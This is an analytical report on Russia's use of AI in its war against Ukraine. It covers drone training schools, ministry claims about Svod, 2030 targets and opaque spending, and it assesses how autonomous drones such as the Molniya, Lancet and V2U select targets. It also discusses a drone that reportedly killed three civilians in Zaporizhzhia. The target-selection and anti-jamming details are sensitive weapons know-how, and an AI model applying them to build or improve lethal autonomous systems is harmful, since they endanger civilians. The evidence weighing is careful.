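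Private schools like Archangel can quickly add a new drone or program to their courses, so students try it and the engineers hear about its faults before most of the army has seen it. Archangel's centres also teach students to use software for coordinating reconnaissance and strikes. In August 2025 the volunteer network began working with the arms manufacturer Kalashnikov to choose independent developers' designs for mass production.

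The Defence Ministry copied the model in August 2024, when it set up the Rubicon Centre for Advanced Unmanned Technologies, which is both an elite combat unit and a training centre. Rubicon absorbed parts of experienced volunteer formations, including two called "Judgement Day" and "Judgement Night". While fighting in a sector of the front, its operators also open a local school there, standardise procedures and pass on their tactics. Ukrainian units reported that Russian drone crews abruptly became better coordinated and more often attacked the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukraine's drones depend on.

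Belousov announced a separate drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in December 2024, and its deputy commander declared it formed on 12 November 2025. Rubicon is its leading unit. Outside estimates that month put the branch at 10,000 to 20,000 people. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, put it at 80,000 in January 2026, and by May Ukrainian estimates had reached 114,000. Growth this fast probably means the ministry moved many existing drone crews under the new command, as well as recruiting.

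The 2nd Combined Arms Army's experiment with drone crews shows how fast a method can spread once commanders like it. In summer 2025 the army divided its front into 18 sectors in two belts and assigned drone crews to each. By the end of the summer, the Centre group of forces, the wartime command above it, had adopted the scheme with 60 sectors. Rubicon detachments and special forces took a third belt, more than 10 kilometres behind the Ukrainian front line, because they had better equipment and more money. By autumn the group had about 1,700 drone crews. The Foreign Policy Research Institute notes, however, that this concentration of elite units did not bring a breakthrough.

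Nearly all of this describes drones in general. Rubicon's results are evidence of good pilots and good organisation, and would be impressive even if none of its drones had machine vision. The training system matters for AI because it lets the army distribute new software quickly. Instructors at the Voin Centre already train on machine-vision guidance tools. The centre is a state organisation, founded in May 2023, that gives schoolchildren and students initial military training. It planned to start a course for future drone operators in 2026, whose graduates could sign contracts with the Defence Ministry.

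### What the ministry claimed in November 2026

On 24 November 2026 the business daily Kommersant (Коммерсантъ) published an interview by Dmitry Sotak (Сотак) with Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy defence minister for digital development. This part of the section contains only official claims.

Belousov had ordered the ministry to introduce Svod, a set of digital services that show troops what is happening around them, in all Russian groups of forces by September 2026. Shcherbinin told Сотак (2026), in *ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства*, that the ministry had carried out the order because all six groups were using Svod "to one extent or another" that month. By that standard, a few users in each group would have been enough to fulfil the order. Shcherbinin added that the number of users still had to grow.

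The interview also describes methods inside the ministry similar to the volunteers'. Each group of forces now has support centres where soldiers can report faults and propose new functions by secure telephone, messenger or chatbot. Developers then send an update to everyone. The ministry used to leave new software entirely to defence companies. Shcherbinin says in Коммерсантъ's *Минобороны займется критичными для армии IT-разработками* (2026) that the ministry now wants to write the most critical programs itself, under a ten-year plan for digital technology.

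Where existing rules would block a new AI tool, the Defence Ministry can run a "military-technical experiment", in which it limits the number of users, gives them a separate part of the network, and writes the permanent requirements after the trial, according to Коммерсантъ's *В Минобороны рассказали о режиме военно-технических экспериментов* (2026). The ministry already has a reference system, based on a large language model, on a confidential network. More than 2,000 headquarters staff in 35 central departments have access to it, though they may not all use it, according to Коммерсантъ's *Доступ к языковой модели Минобороны получили более 2 тыс. человек* (2026).

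Two news outlets reported the most striking claim differently. Коммерсантъ's *В Минобороны рассказали о боевой апробации ИИ-систем* (2026) reports that the ministry is introducing AI to analyse the situation and that some of the tools are in combat trials. In РИА Новости's *В Минобороны рассказали о боевой апробации ИИ для принятия решений* (2026), the state news agency described AI that makes it possible to take decisions on the battlefield, which readers could easily take to mean that software commands troops. Kommersant conducted the interview, so its wording is safer to rely on, but it still rests on one official's word.

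### The targets for 2030

The national AI strategy and a draft strategy for unmanned aviation contain numbers that outsiders can, in principle, check.

| Target | Baseline | Goal for 2030 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 0.073 exaflop | 1 exaflop | almost 14 times |
| AI specialists graduating each year | 3,048 (2022) | 15,500 | about 5 times |
| Larger drones produced each year | none given | about 130,000 | unknown |
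| Yearly market for AI services | 12 billion roubles (2022) | 60 billion roubles | 5 times |

An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. There is some evidence of new computing capacity: Moscow State University launched a supercomputer for AI in August 2023, according to Zysk's *Struggling, Not Crumbling*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute in London. T-invariant reports that the machine, the MSU-270, was assembled from chips bought on the grey market. The head of the university's AI institute, Putin's daughter Katerina Tikhonova, conceded that Russia was following supercomputing trends, not setting them. The machine is progress, but it does not show how much of the fourteenfold increase Russia has achieved.

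To reach the goal for graduates, universities would have to increase their output by more than a fifth every year from 2022 to 2030. A degree programme takes years to produce its first graduates, so most of the increase would have to come late in the decade. The figure also counts diplomas, which are weak evidence of graduates' ability or of whether they stay in the country.

The drone target of 130,000 cannot include the small drones that armies use up at the front, because one Russian army alone received 560 attack drones a day for part of its operations, a rate of about 204,000 a year. Russia's huge output of small drones is therefore not progress towards the target. The target comes from a draft, which also projects 350,000 drones a year by 2035 and about 200 new component makers in addition to the existing 220. Kronshtadt's troubles suggest that production of larger drones is harder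 to expand than that of small ones.

Past targets are a reason for caution. In a 2019 plan, the government forecast that the Russian market for AI technology would reach 160 billion roubles by 2024. In the revised plan of 2022, it cut that forecast to 14 billion. The current strategy's goal for 2030 is well under half of the 2019 forecast for 2024, although the strategy may define the market somewhat differently from the two plans.

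### Why nobody can put a figure on the spending

Russia does not publish what it spends on military AI, and Zysk gives several reasons why outsiders cannot work it out. Budgets for new military technology are usually secret. AI is rarely bought separately from the missiles, drones, jammers and command systems that contain it, and the price of a missile does not show what its software cost. The money also comes through many channels, some of them civilian.

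The war has made spending on military AI harder to track. CSIS found that the companies most successful at putting AI into weapons also sell to civilian customers, so an oil company that pays for pipeline inspection may be financing software that later guides a weapon. Volunteers and private funds have also paid for drone assembly and training with money that never passes through the defence budget.

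Zysk found deep cuts in civilian budgets, which can at least show how well the government funds its plans. In August 2020 Russian media reported that the federal AI project would get 27.7 billion roubles over four years instead of 124.8 billion. The 2019 plan had called for 56.8 billion roubles of state money up to 2024. The 2022 revision cut this to 24.6 billion over seven years, about a quarter as much per year. The Advanced Research Foundation, Russia's agency for risky military research, had a budget of 3.8 billion roubles (about €90 million) in 2013, and less in several of the following years. Its American counterpart, DARPA, received about $3.8 billion in 2022.

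These figures are old and mostly civilian, and military AI may have fared better. In its draft budget for 2024, the government planned to raise defence spending by 68 percent, to 6 percent of GDP. Some of that money has surely gone to AI, but the defence budget also pays for shells, wages and compensation for the wounded.

Eurasia Daily Monitor reported in early 2025 that Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko had announced "5 percent of the state budget" for scientific research in AI. He probably meant 5 percent of the state's research funds, since 5 percent of all state spending would be implausibly large, especially during a war. The announcement also covered civilian science.

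### What slows Russia down

Emigration does the most lasting damage. Programmers, leading scientists and university professors left after the invasion, adding to a long decline in expertise in the defence industry. Russia loses both the people who would do the research and those who would teach the 15,500 graduates a year.

Sanctions raise the price of chips and make supplies irregular, but they have not stopped chips from reaching Russia. They also drove out foreign companies. In an unusually frank admission, German Gref, the Sberbank chief executive who had led the work on the government's AI plan, warned that Russian firms could not replace the lost competition and that there is no innovation without competition.

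Zysk argues that officials who hand out state funds tend to choose projects by political criteria, and that corruption and weak protection for intellectual property discourage inventors who might compete. It is doubtful whether one directorate can manage 1,200 organisations well under these conditions. Putin has responded by adding a headquarters and a commission on top of it, which could settle disputes between ministries or just add more approvals.

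The war takes most of the money. T-invariant estimates that it costs roughly $100 billion a year and says Russia might have been able to afford a serious attempt at large-scale computing if it were at peace.

These problems affect the Kremlin's programmes more than the garage workshops, because cheap drones depend far less on research. In 2023, Zysk thought that isolation and hardship might stifle Russian innovation, but that demand for weapons soldiers could use immediately might speed up military AI. The Molniya drone, which entered combat in 2024, fits the idea that demand would speed up development. But its makers needed the state to pay for mass production, so they also depend on its strained budget.

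## How autonomous are the drones Russia uses in Ukraine?

In most of the Russian attack drones that analysts have examined, the AI operates only after a person has chosen the target. The mass-produced Molniya works this way, and the more expensive Lancet probably does too. Two other drones seem to pick out objects to attack with nobody watching. One is the V2U, a small attack drone that Ukrainian observers described in 2025. The other is a version of the Molniya without an antenna, which Russia has tested over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026.

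| Drone | What a person does | What the software does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Molniya | Flies the drone and locks on to a target | Steers the final approach | Russian online channels, interviews with soldiers |
| Lancet | Chooses the target before the attack | Refines the final approach if the operator switches it on | One operator's account, strike footage |
| Orion | Flies the drone remotely | Gives limited assistance | Recovered drones |
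| Shahed/Geran | Sets the destination; can steer some versions by radio | Navigates by camera in newer versions | Recovered drones, official statements |
| V2U | Plans the mission | Navigates and probably selects targets | Recovered drones, observed flights |
| Molniya without an antenna | Sends the drone to a particular place | Navigates and probably selects an object there | Recovered drones and their software |

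### Molniya: the pilot chooses and the software follows

The pilot of a standard Molniya watches video from the drone's camera, picks a target and locks on to it. According to CSIS, an onboard program then finds a moving patch of the picture that stands out from its background and keeps the drone heading towards it. If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone continues its attack without the pilot.

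The program follows a target by its contrast and movement without identifying it, so it treats a tank and an ambulance alike, and only the pilot can tell them apart. Television-guided missiles of the 1970s similarly homed in on contrast, and it is debatable whether the Molniya's version counts as AI.

This crude method needs little computing power and no pictures of enemy vehicles to learn from. New paint can confuse software that compares a target with stored images, but it should have much less effect on software that only follows a moving shape. The weakness is presumably clutter, since smoke or a second vehicle crossing the picture could draw the drone away from its target.

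In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and about 400 Lancets. Price explains much of the difference. Even at $5,000 each, the price of the reconnaissance version, the Molniya-2s would have cost $11 million in total, compared with $20 million for the Lancets at $50,000 each.

These figures count launches, not hits, and they don't show how often pilots used the homing software. A pilot with a clear radio link can fly into the target by hand. Molniya-2s therefore made at most 2,200 AI-guided attacks that month, and may have made far fewer.

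### Lancet: an assistant called Ira

Crews find and choose targets for the Lancet, a drone made by ZALA Aero, a company linked to Kalashnikov. In the attacks CSIS describes, a reconnaissance drone finds a possible target and sends video to a ground station. The crew there identify and choose the target before any software on the Lancet is involved, then send the Lancet the target's coordinates and pictures.

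It is harder to establish what that software does at the end of the flight. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that Russia first used a drone with machine vision, the Lancet-3, in mid to late 2023. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* found no real confirmation of such use that year beyond promotional videos and Russian media reports.

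The Lancet's automatic lock-on also had faults. In footage from late January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last minute and struck a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War noted that other videos showed Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but none showed them attacking camouflaged targets.

ZALA has since then reportedly retrained its software on more and better pictures, so that a Lancet can aim at a vulnerable part of a vehicle. The best evidence that the lock-on now works is an interview with a Lancet operator cited by CSIS. The operator said that a crew can switch on an AI aid called "Ira" for the final approach, and that it "takes over and does the job", even against fast armoured vehicles.

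CSIS concludes that Ira runs on the same software as IRRA, a program on ZALA's civilian drones that looks for fires, floods and faults in energy infrastructure. A link is plausible because the same company makes both and the names are nearly identical. But IRRA finds things in video and marks them for a person to look at, while Ira steers a weapon, and the similar names don't establish that the two share software.

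ZALA has also credited Lancets with hitting Magura V7s, fast Ukrainian sea drones that reportedly carried anti-aircraft missiles. Hitting a fast boat with automatic guidance would be impressive. But Ukrainian technical specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that a person had probably steered the Lancet all the way, because its manoeuvres would be hard to explain if an onboard algorithm were in control. They were judging from video, which is weaker evidence than a recovered computer. They also assessed only one engagement, so Ira may still work in others.

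Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, told Euromaidan Press that data from ZALA's munitions showed their AI "getting better and better". Hipp has a commercial reason to sound worried because he develops rival target-recognition software, but his remark is consistent with the reports of retraining.

The Tyuvik, a light attack drone, went into serial production in May 2025. Developers say that its operator also chooses the target, and that the drone can then strike it without a radio link.

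The Orion drone shows why manufacturers' claims about AI need checking. Its maker, Kronshtadt, has advertised AI-assisted displays for Orion operators since 2021. When Ukrainian specialists examined Orions that their forces had shot down, they did not find the kind of onboard computer that such AI usually needs. CSIS concluded that the Orion was an ordinary piloted drone and not even semi-autonomous. Kronshtadt has also promoted a drone swarm controlled by one operator, but CSIS found no public evidence that Russia has used it, and Ukrainian soldiers could not confirm its use.

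### Which AI functions do Shaheds have?

The Shahed is an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that Russia builds under the name Geran. The basic version flies to coordinates that its crew enter before launch. It needs no camera or AI to do this, so a strike on a power station hundreds of kilometres away is not evidence that the Geran had either.

Frontliner dates the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed with a camera, an AI module and a radio control system to 19 June 2025. The camera and radio link let a distant operator see where the drone is going and steer it. The AI module might recognise landmarks, keep the drone on a target that the operator has chosen, or search for targets. When a drone also has radio control, the presence of an AI module does not show whether the operator or the software chose the target.

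Navigation is the best-documented function in the newer models. The Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN (2026), in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, identified a Russian navigation module called Susanin that is in use on the Geran-4, the Geran-5 and the Molniya. It matches the camera view with stored terrain pictures, as some Ukrainian long-range drones do. (Molfar is a Ukrainian investigative group, and AIN is a Ukrainian technology news site.)

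American Tomahawk cruise missiles already navigated by matching pictures of the ground in the 1980s, and Russia's Kh-101 missile does it with a unit that weighs about 20 kilograms. A computer the size of a credit card can now do the same work, which makes the method cheap enough for a mass-produced drone.

According to Molfar and AIN, a computer of about this power is enough to home in on an object that an operator has selected, but software that detects and classifies possible targets by itself usually runs on a more powerful module. A drone found with a weak computer therefore probably did not choose its own targets. A more powerful computer makes independent target selection possible but doesn't show that the drone had the necessary software.

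Claims that Gerans choose their own targets need to be read with caution. Frontliner writes that the Geran-4 "detects and strikes targets on its own", but the Susanin module helps it navigate, which is a different task from detecting targets. In June 2026 the Russian Defence Ministry revealed a Geran version called "Seeker". Experts interviewed for *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT, thought the drone might have machine vision, but they were interpreting little more than its name.

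On 12 August 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence announced that it had found a stronger computer, the Nvidia Jetson Orin, in another long-range weapon, the new S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile. The Jetson Orin is small and suited to image recognition, so the missile may have target-recognition software, but the finding does not prove that it does.

Russia would have good reasons to add such software to its long-range weapons. Without a satellite network or a chain of relays, a crew can't see video from a drone deep inside Ukraine, so it can only attack objects whose coordinates it knows in advance. A drone that recognised targets could attack moving ones, such as trains. Molfar and AIN argue that even a hypothetical error rate of 25 percent would not deter Russia, because the drones are cheap and numerous.

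### The case that the V2U is fully autonomous

In an April 2026 study by Kateryna Bondar, CSIS judged the V2U "likely" to be fully autonomous. The drone carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and usually flies 40 to 60 kilometres. A reconnaissance version carries extra batteries instead of the warhead and lands by parachute.

Bondar's first piece of evidence is a change in the communications equipment found in intercepted V2U drones. Those that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 had LTE modems, which connect to ordinary mobile phone networks and could have linked the drones to an operator. Those intercepted that October and November had no modem or other equipment for external communication, so they had no control link to jam.

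Yet these drones carried a powerful computer. According to CSIS, it reportedly ran a trained image-recognition program that could pick out vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. A drone meant only to fly to fixed coordinates would have little need for such a program.

The V2Us also appeared to behave as a group. Observers saw six or seven fly in a staggered formation, and CSIS reports that when air defences destroyed one, the others took evasive action and regrouped. Their wings had distinctive markings, which may have let each drone identify the others by camera, without radio contact.

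In May 2025, seven V2U drones reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS takes this as a sign that the drones selected the target themselves and made decisions as a group.

### How strong is that case?

The May 2025 incident came before the interceptions in June and July, when V2Us still had modems. If the drones in May also had them, an operator could have seen the vehicles on video and ordered the attack. Steering seven drones at once over a mobile network would be difficult, so independent target selection remains a reasonable explanation. But the lack of modems in October and November doesn't rule out human control in an attack five months earlier.

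It is also unclear how anyone knew that the drones had left their planned mission. A witness on the ground could see them circle and attack, but would need the mission data to know where they were supposed to go. The case would be stronger if investigators had documented similar behaviour in a group of V2Us, then recovered one from that group and found that it had no modem.

CSIS treats its interpretation of the wing markings as an inference it cannot confirm. Coloured wings might help launch crews tell the drones apart, and drones with carefully timed routes can fly in formation without detecting one another. Evasion and regrouping after a loss would be harder to explain this way. Frontliner later credited the V2U with coordination "across dozens of drones", far more than the six or seven that CSIS describes.

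The lack of a modem is good evidence that nobody steered the later drones after launch. It does not show that they chose their own targets, because a cruise missile that flies to fixed coordinates has no pilot either. The case that they did depends on the computer and its software. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War described a similar drone that reportedly detected, classified and selected targets by itself, with no operator authorising the strike. The institute did not name the model, but the coloured wings, 3-kilogram warhead and onboard computer all match the V2U.

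CSIS also reports that the V2U's software recognises things by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", meaning that it does not sort them into categories such as "tank" or "bus". But the kind of software CSIS names normally does sort objects into categories, and the Institute for the Study of War also described a drone that classifies targets. If CSIS is right, the V2U may be able to find a cluster of vehicles without being able to tell military ones from civilian ones.

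Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash" who advises President Volodymyr Zelensky on defence technology, has concluded from the V2U's growing storage that its image-recognition models are getting bigger. In remarks that RT quoted in September 2026, he said that V2Us used to carry 128 gigabytes of storage and now carried two, three or sometimes four terabytes. But models of this type usually need less than one gigabyte, so most of the space probably holds terrain pictures or recorded video. Terrain pictures could still help the drone navigate, and recorded flights could help its developers train the next version.

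None of this shows how well the V2U selects targets. To measure that, investigators would need to know how many drones Russia launched, what was in each one's view, what it attacked and what it should have attacked. Neither CSIS nor the Institute for the Study of War gives a hit rate. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that weapons that search, identify, decide and attack without supervision were still "extremely difficult to make reliable at scale". The programmer also said that recognition quickly becomes less reliable when a target takes up only a few pixels of the image.

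Information about civilian harm from V2Us is also limited. CSIS writes that Russia has continued to deploy the drone "despite resulting civilian casualties", but its account of the V2U does not include the number of people killed or wounded.

The best available figure for how many V2Us Russia uses dates from June 2025, when the Institute for the Study of War reported that Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six. That rate would amount to 900 to 1,500 drones a month, at least twice the number of Lancets that Russia reportedly launched that September. Russia may have kept it up only briefly. It was also small compared with the 560 attack drones a day that one Russian army received that summer.

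The V2Us of late 2025 therefore likely flew and attacked with nobody in control. The evidence is too weak to say that they likely cooperate as a swarm, and it does not establish whether they attack the right targets.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The New York Times investigated the attack. *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation by the independent Russian news site Meduza, explains why Ukrainian experts believe the drone was autonomous.

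The drones that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers in the wreckage. Ukrainian officials said one of these was not encrypted, so experts could see the terrain pictures that kept the drone on course and the code that showed which kinds of objects its developers had trained it to recognise and attack.

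This is stronger evidence of target selection than the V2U's flight patterns, because it comes from the software itself. But people still made much of the decision. Operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, and the software was supposed to choose what to hit there. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone never reached one, because it failed to get around a building near the station and exploded close by.

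Some of the coverage obscured the human role. Ruberry (2026) was headlined *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, and Dubow (2026) wrote in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that the drone "determined targets on its own". If the Ukrainian account is right, people decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and software only chose which part of it to hit. A flying error, rather than the software's choice of target, then seems to have determined where the drone exploded. A pilot with a working video link might have flown around the building, so the lack of a pilot may well have mattered.

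The attack is also hard to classify under the United Nations group's working characterization, which distinguishes specific targets from classes of targets, because the planners had apparently identified a specific place and a class of object within it.

The public evidence has gaps too. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in The New York Times's article. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones, and the reporters photographed the computer in each. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product, which settles what the hardware was, but the description of the code comes from the Ukrainian side, a party to the war. That description does not depend on this one attack, since Ukraine had found similar drones without antennas before 6 July.

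Dubow thought this might be the first time Russia had used a drone whose onboard AI alone chose what to attack. That is hard to reconcile with the case for the V2U, which CSIS had published more than four months earlier. Bondar made the narrower claim that this was the first documented instance of an autonomous Russian drone killing civilians. Her claim is compatible with CSIS's earlier mention of civilian casualties from the V2U if those people were injured rather than killed, or if nobody could connect their deaths to autonomous targeting.

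Two months after the attack, Beskrestnov described what he had found in data from downed drones, apparently including Molniyas. Most of the data was encrypted, but the rest contained names of objects that the software could recognise, such as "tank", "car", "railway" and "locomotive". He also mentioned Nova Poshta, a private Ukrainian parcel company, which suggests that Russian developers have trained some drones to find civilian targets.

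According to Beskrestnov, a crew could tell such a drone to find a railway, follow it until it came to a train and attack the locomotive. This would be much more autonomous than the attack on the petrol station, because nobody would have picked out the train or its location. But he was explaining what the drones could do, not describing a particular attack.

RT took these remarks from the Ukrainian outlet Strana.ua and presented them as an admission that Ukraine had fallen behind. The Russian business outlet BFM.ru also reported Beskrestnov's view in *В Киеве заявили о технологическом преимуществе России в ИИ-дронах* (2026). A Ukrainian adviser who wants more money and attention for drone defence and a Russian state broadcaster both have reason to stress Russian progress, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if their interests conflicted on this point. The list of object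 names is more valuable because other specialists could check it against the same data.

### The revolution that had not arrived

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones "on the battlefield at scale", and that promises of an immediate revolution were premature. It did not count drones that lock on to a target as fully AI-enabled, because a person still has to tell them what the target is. Frontliner wrote that AI modules had already come into widespread use on Russian drones in 2024, but it counts software for terminal guidance, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

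In the same report, the Institute for the Study of War also describes the coloured-winged drone, which reportedly met its strict definition, and gives the estimate of 30 to 50 launches a day. The institute describes those flights as tests and qualifies most of its details about the drone with "reportedly". Its conclusion was therefore about how widely the armies used AI drones and how mature those drones were, and it did not rule out that a drone meeting its definition existed.

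Kateryna Stepanenko, a Russia researcher at the institute, went further in the spring of 2026, telling Euromaidan Press that automatic decision-making was "still missing and we're not really seeing it", and that Russian operators still had to determine the target. At about the same time, CSIS reported that Russia had probably fielded a drone that did not need an operator to do this. Stepanenko may have meant typical Russian drones, while CSIS was writing about one unusual model. Even so, the V2Us without modems already made it doubtful that automatic decision-making was missing, and the code from Zaporizhzhia has made that claim harder to defend.

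The finding about scale has held up better. In August 2026 Meduza reported that both armies had so far used machine vision on a large scale only at the end of an attack, after an operator chose the target. Ukraine was still describing the flights over Zaporizhzhia as tests. The institute had also predicted that AI drones might begin with specific tasks, such as striking certain types of target, before they could operate fully on the battlefield. A drone that looks for propane tanks at a petrol station fits that prediction.

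The institute's researchers quoted a Ukrainian manufacturer as saying in May 2025 that terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances, but was still poor on the small quadcopters that soldiers use along the front. This helps explain Russia's progress with the Molniya, the Lancet and the V2U, which all have fixed wings. Success with them does not mean that Russia can automate its much larger fleet of short-range drones as easily.

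Recent changes to the Molniya also suggest that pilots remain important. In September, Mukhina (2026) reported in *Russia is switching its cheap Molniya strike drones to digital video* that Ukraine's analogue detectors would not pick up the new digital signal. A live video link is mainly useful when a pilot is watching it. In November, Beskrestnov warned that Russian forces had begun to use more Molniyas with fibre-optic control in several areas, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming*.

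CSIS presented the Molniya's homing software as a way to resist jamming without the weight of a cable. But the software helps only after the pilot has found a target and locked on, whereas a cable lets the pilot see and steer throughout the flight. If Molniyas could already find the right targets reliably by themselves, Russian units would have little reason to give up range or explosives to carry a cable.

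## What does AI do in Russian command and control?

Most of the software that Russian troops use to direct fire works without AI. It saves a great deal of time by connecting a drone operator, a digital map and a gun crew. AI is more established in recognising objects in images and, more recently, in searching documents at headquarters. The Defence Ministry says it is testing AI that recommends targets, but it has published no results.

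### The single system Russia wanted

Luzin writes in *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army* that Soviet engineers began developing automated command systems in the 1950s, alongside their missiles. Russia now aims to build a single digital network that links every sensor, headquarters and weapon, from small units at the front to the country's military leadership. It would collect reports, display the situation, pass on orders and keep records, to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. CSIS compares it with Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect all its forces. The network was meant to provide the information dominance that CNA found Russian strategists writing about in 2021.

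The ministry has worked on the foundations since the early 2000s. It issued state standards for terminology, system design and communications, and in 2013 it adopted a Russian operating system, Astra Linux, for its command systems. The Unified Tactical-Level Control System, the part meant for front-line units, did badly. Russian forces reportedly used it in a 2016 exercise, and it was in production by 2018, but reports from the field described unreliable data links, patchy integration between units and weak resistance to jamming.

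CSIS blames organisation more than technology. The ministry relies on Soviet-era state institutes that are good at missiles and jammers but have few people who can write modern software. Before starting a project, the institutes survey its future users, still largely on paper, and the answers often reach developers late or incomplete. Low pay is unlikely to have helped the institutes recruit. Luzin found the ministry's main institute for this work advertising for a researcher in applied mathematics at 30,000 to 40,000 roubles a month, or about $400 to $540.

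After the invasion, Russian forces could not wait for the whole network. The military recognised that Ukraine was passing information between drones and artillery much faster, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russian Military Drones* (2023). Soldiers improvised with civilian products, marking targets in AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, and streaming drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers. But in early 2025 a copy of AlpineQuest containing spyware sent its users' locations and files to whoever had planted it. Russia banned Discord in 2024, although many units still reached it through virtual private networks.

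Volunteers and civilian engineers wrote replacements that each solved one problem. A program that only corrects artillery fire can be useful as soon as one drone crew and one battery have it, but a military-wide network delivers most of its benefits only once every level has compatible radios, databases and procedures.

### One fire mission through Glaz/Groza

Glaz/Groza ("Eye/Thunderstorm") is the best documented of these tools. CSIS could not identify its developer but thinks it dates from 2023. Trial versions reached units in early 2024, and by August 2025 many drone and artillery units were using it routinely. Glaz runs on the drone operator's controller or tablet, and Groza on a second tablet or a laptop.

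Before Glaz/Groza, observers estimated distances by eye from landmarks and radioed them to the artillery, according to www1.ru (2025), a Russian technology site. With Glaz/Groza, a mission goes as follows.

| Step | What happens | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Find | The operator spots a target in the drone's video | Human judgement |
| Mark | The operator puts the crosshair on it and clicks | Human judgement |
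| Locate | Glaz derives the target's coordinates from the drone's flight data | Geometry |
| Pass on | The target appears on Groza's map on a teammate's screen | Data link |
| Calculate | Groza works out range, direction and barrel elevation | Stored firing tables |
| Fire | An officer sends these settings to the gun crew | Human decision |
| Correct | The operator clicks where the shell landed, and Groza recalculates | Human observation and arithmetic |

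None of these steps requires machine learning. Software can calculate where the crosshair meets the ground from the drone's position and height and the angle of its camera. Firing tables list how a gun must be set to hit a target at a given distance, and artillery officers used printed ones before they had computers. Machine learning would be most useful at the start, to detect a camouflaged howitzer the operator had missed, but CSIS does not report that Glaz can do this.

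Even so, CSIS says the software has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. "Hours" was probably the slow end of the old practice, and CSIS provides no data from timed missions. In *Russian Army Implements Glaz/Groza Command and Control System*, the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi makes the narrower claim that a gunner can aim within two to four minutes of entering the coordinates, altitude and weather. That figure excludes the time needed to find the target and get permission to fire. A Russian battery that responds much faster than it did in 2022 may be using nothing more advanced than a shared map and a ballistic calculator.

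Groza is now also used outside artillery. Drone units can use it to reserve radio frequencies and plan routes, which is meant to stop them from jamming one another. The Archangel volunteer school teaches the whole Groza package in ten days.

### What Svod does, and who has it

Svod is the ministry's attempt to give units a common picture of the battlefield. CSIS reports that developers had worked on it since 2024, but CSIS could not tell whether it was a new design or a reworked version of earlier projects. Defence Minister Belousov announced trials in August 2025. That December he said commanders from platoon level upwards would share a secure network with maps, satellite images, weather reports and data on the air and ground situation, according to TASS's *Svod system data can be used to train military AIs*. Ordinary soldiers with an authorised device can also use Svod.

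Officials describe Svod's role differently. In July 2026 Major General Konstantin Nechaev, commander of the Centre group of forces, told Belousov that Svod had made it possible to automate fire against the enemy, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Система "Свод" позволила автоматизировать огневое поражение ВСУ* (2026). In November, Deputy Defence Minister Shcherbinin told Сотак that Svod provides information and is not an automated system for commanding troops. Both could be right if Nechaev meant that Svod automatically passes targets to gun crews, much as Groza does, while people still give the orders.

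There is little evidence of AI in Svod. Rossiyskaya Gazeta says the platform uses AI to process information but does not name a specific task that the AI performs. Shcherbinin said that Svod keeps all the data it receives and that developers can use this data to train military AI, but this does not show that anyone has begun. The title of United24 Media's *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called “Svod”* (2026) therefore goes further than the ministry's claims.

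The ministry says that all six groups of forces use Svod, but that does not show how many soldiers have it. The Centre group got it first and had used it for ten months when Nechaev told Belousov that opinions were entirely positive in the units "where this system is used". That wording suggests that some of his units still did not have it. C2COE, a NATO-accredited centre in the Netherlands that studies command and control, wrote in March 2026 that how quickly Svod spread would depend on production, training and resilient communications.

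In June 2026 the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал, citing the Institute for the Study of War, reported in *В России тестируют новую единую систему управления боем* that Russia was testing a new battle-management system, due to reach troops by autumn. The timing fits Svod, but this may be a separate system.

### How mature is the AI?

NASA developed the nine technology readiness levels that the Russian military uses to rate its AI. Levels one to three cover research, from a basic principle to a proof that the idea can work. At levels four and five, developers test components in a laboratory and then in more realistic conditions. At level six, a prototype works in realistic conditions, and at level seven, it works where people will use it. Level eight is a finished system that has passed its tests, and level nine is one that has worked in real operations.

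CSIS reports ratings of one to three for Russia's language software, which means it is still at the research stage. Image and sound software is rated six to nine, a range that covers everything from a promising prototype to a weapon that has worked in combat. The scale doesn't measure accuracy or how widely software is available. Software at level nine can still miss a well-hidden tank, or be available to only a handful of units.

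Much of the support for the high rating comes from drones, whose guidance software has been used extensively in combat. Russian developers can build such software with Platform-GNS, which gives defence companies and military bodies free tools for training image-recognition networks. The evidence for command posts is weaker. CSIS describes developers building image recognition into prototypes of control and targeting systems, which falls short of routine use.

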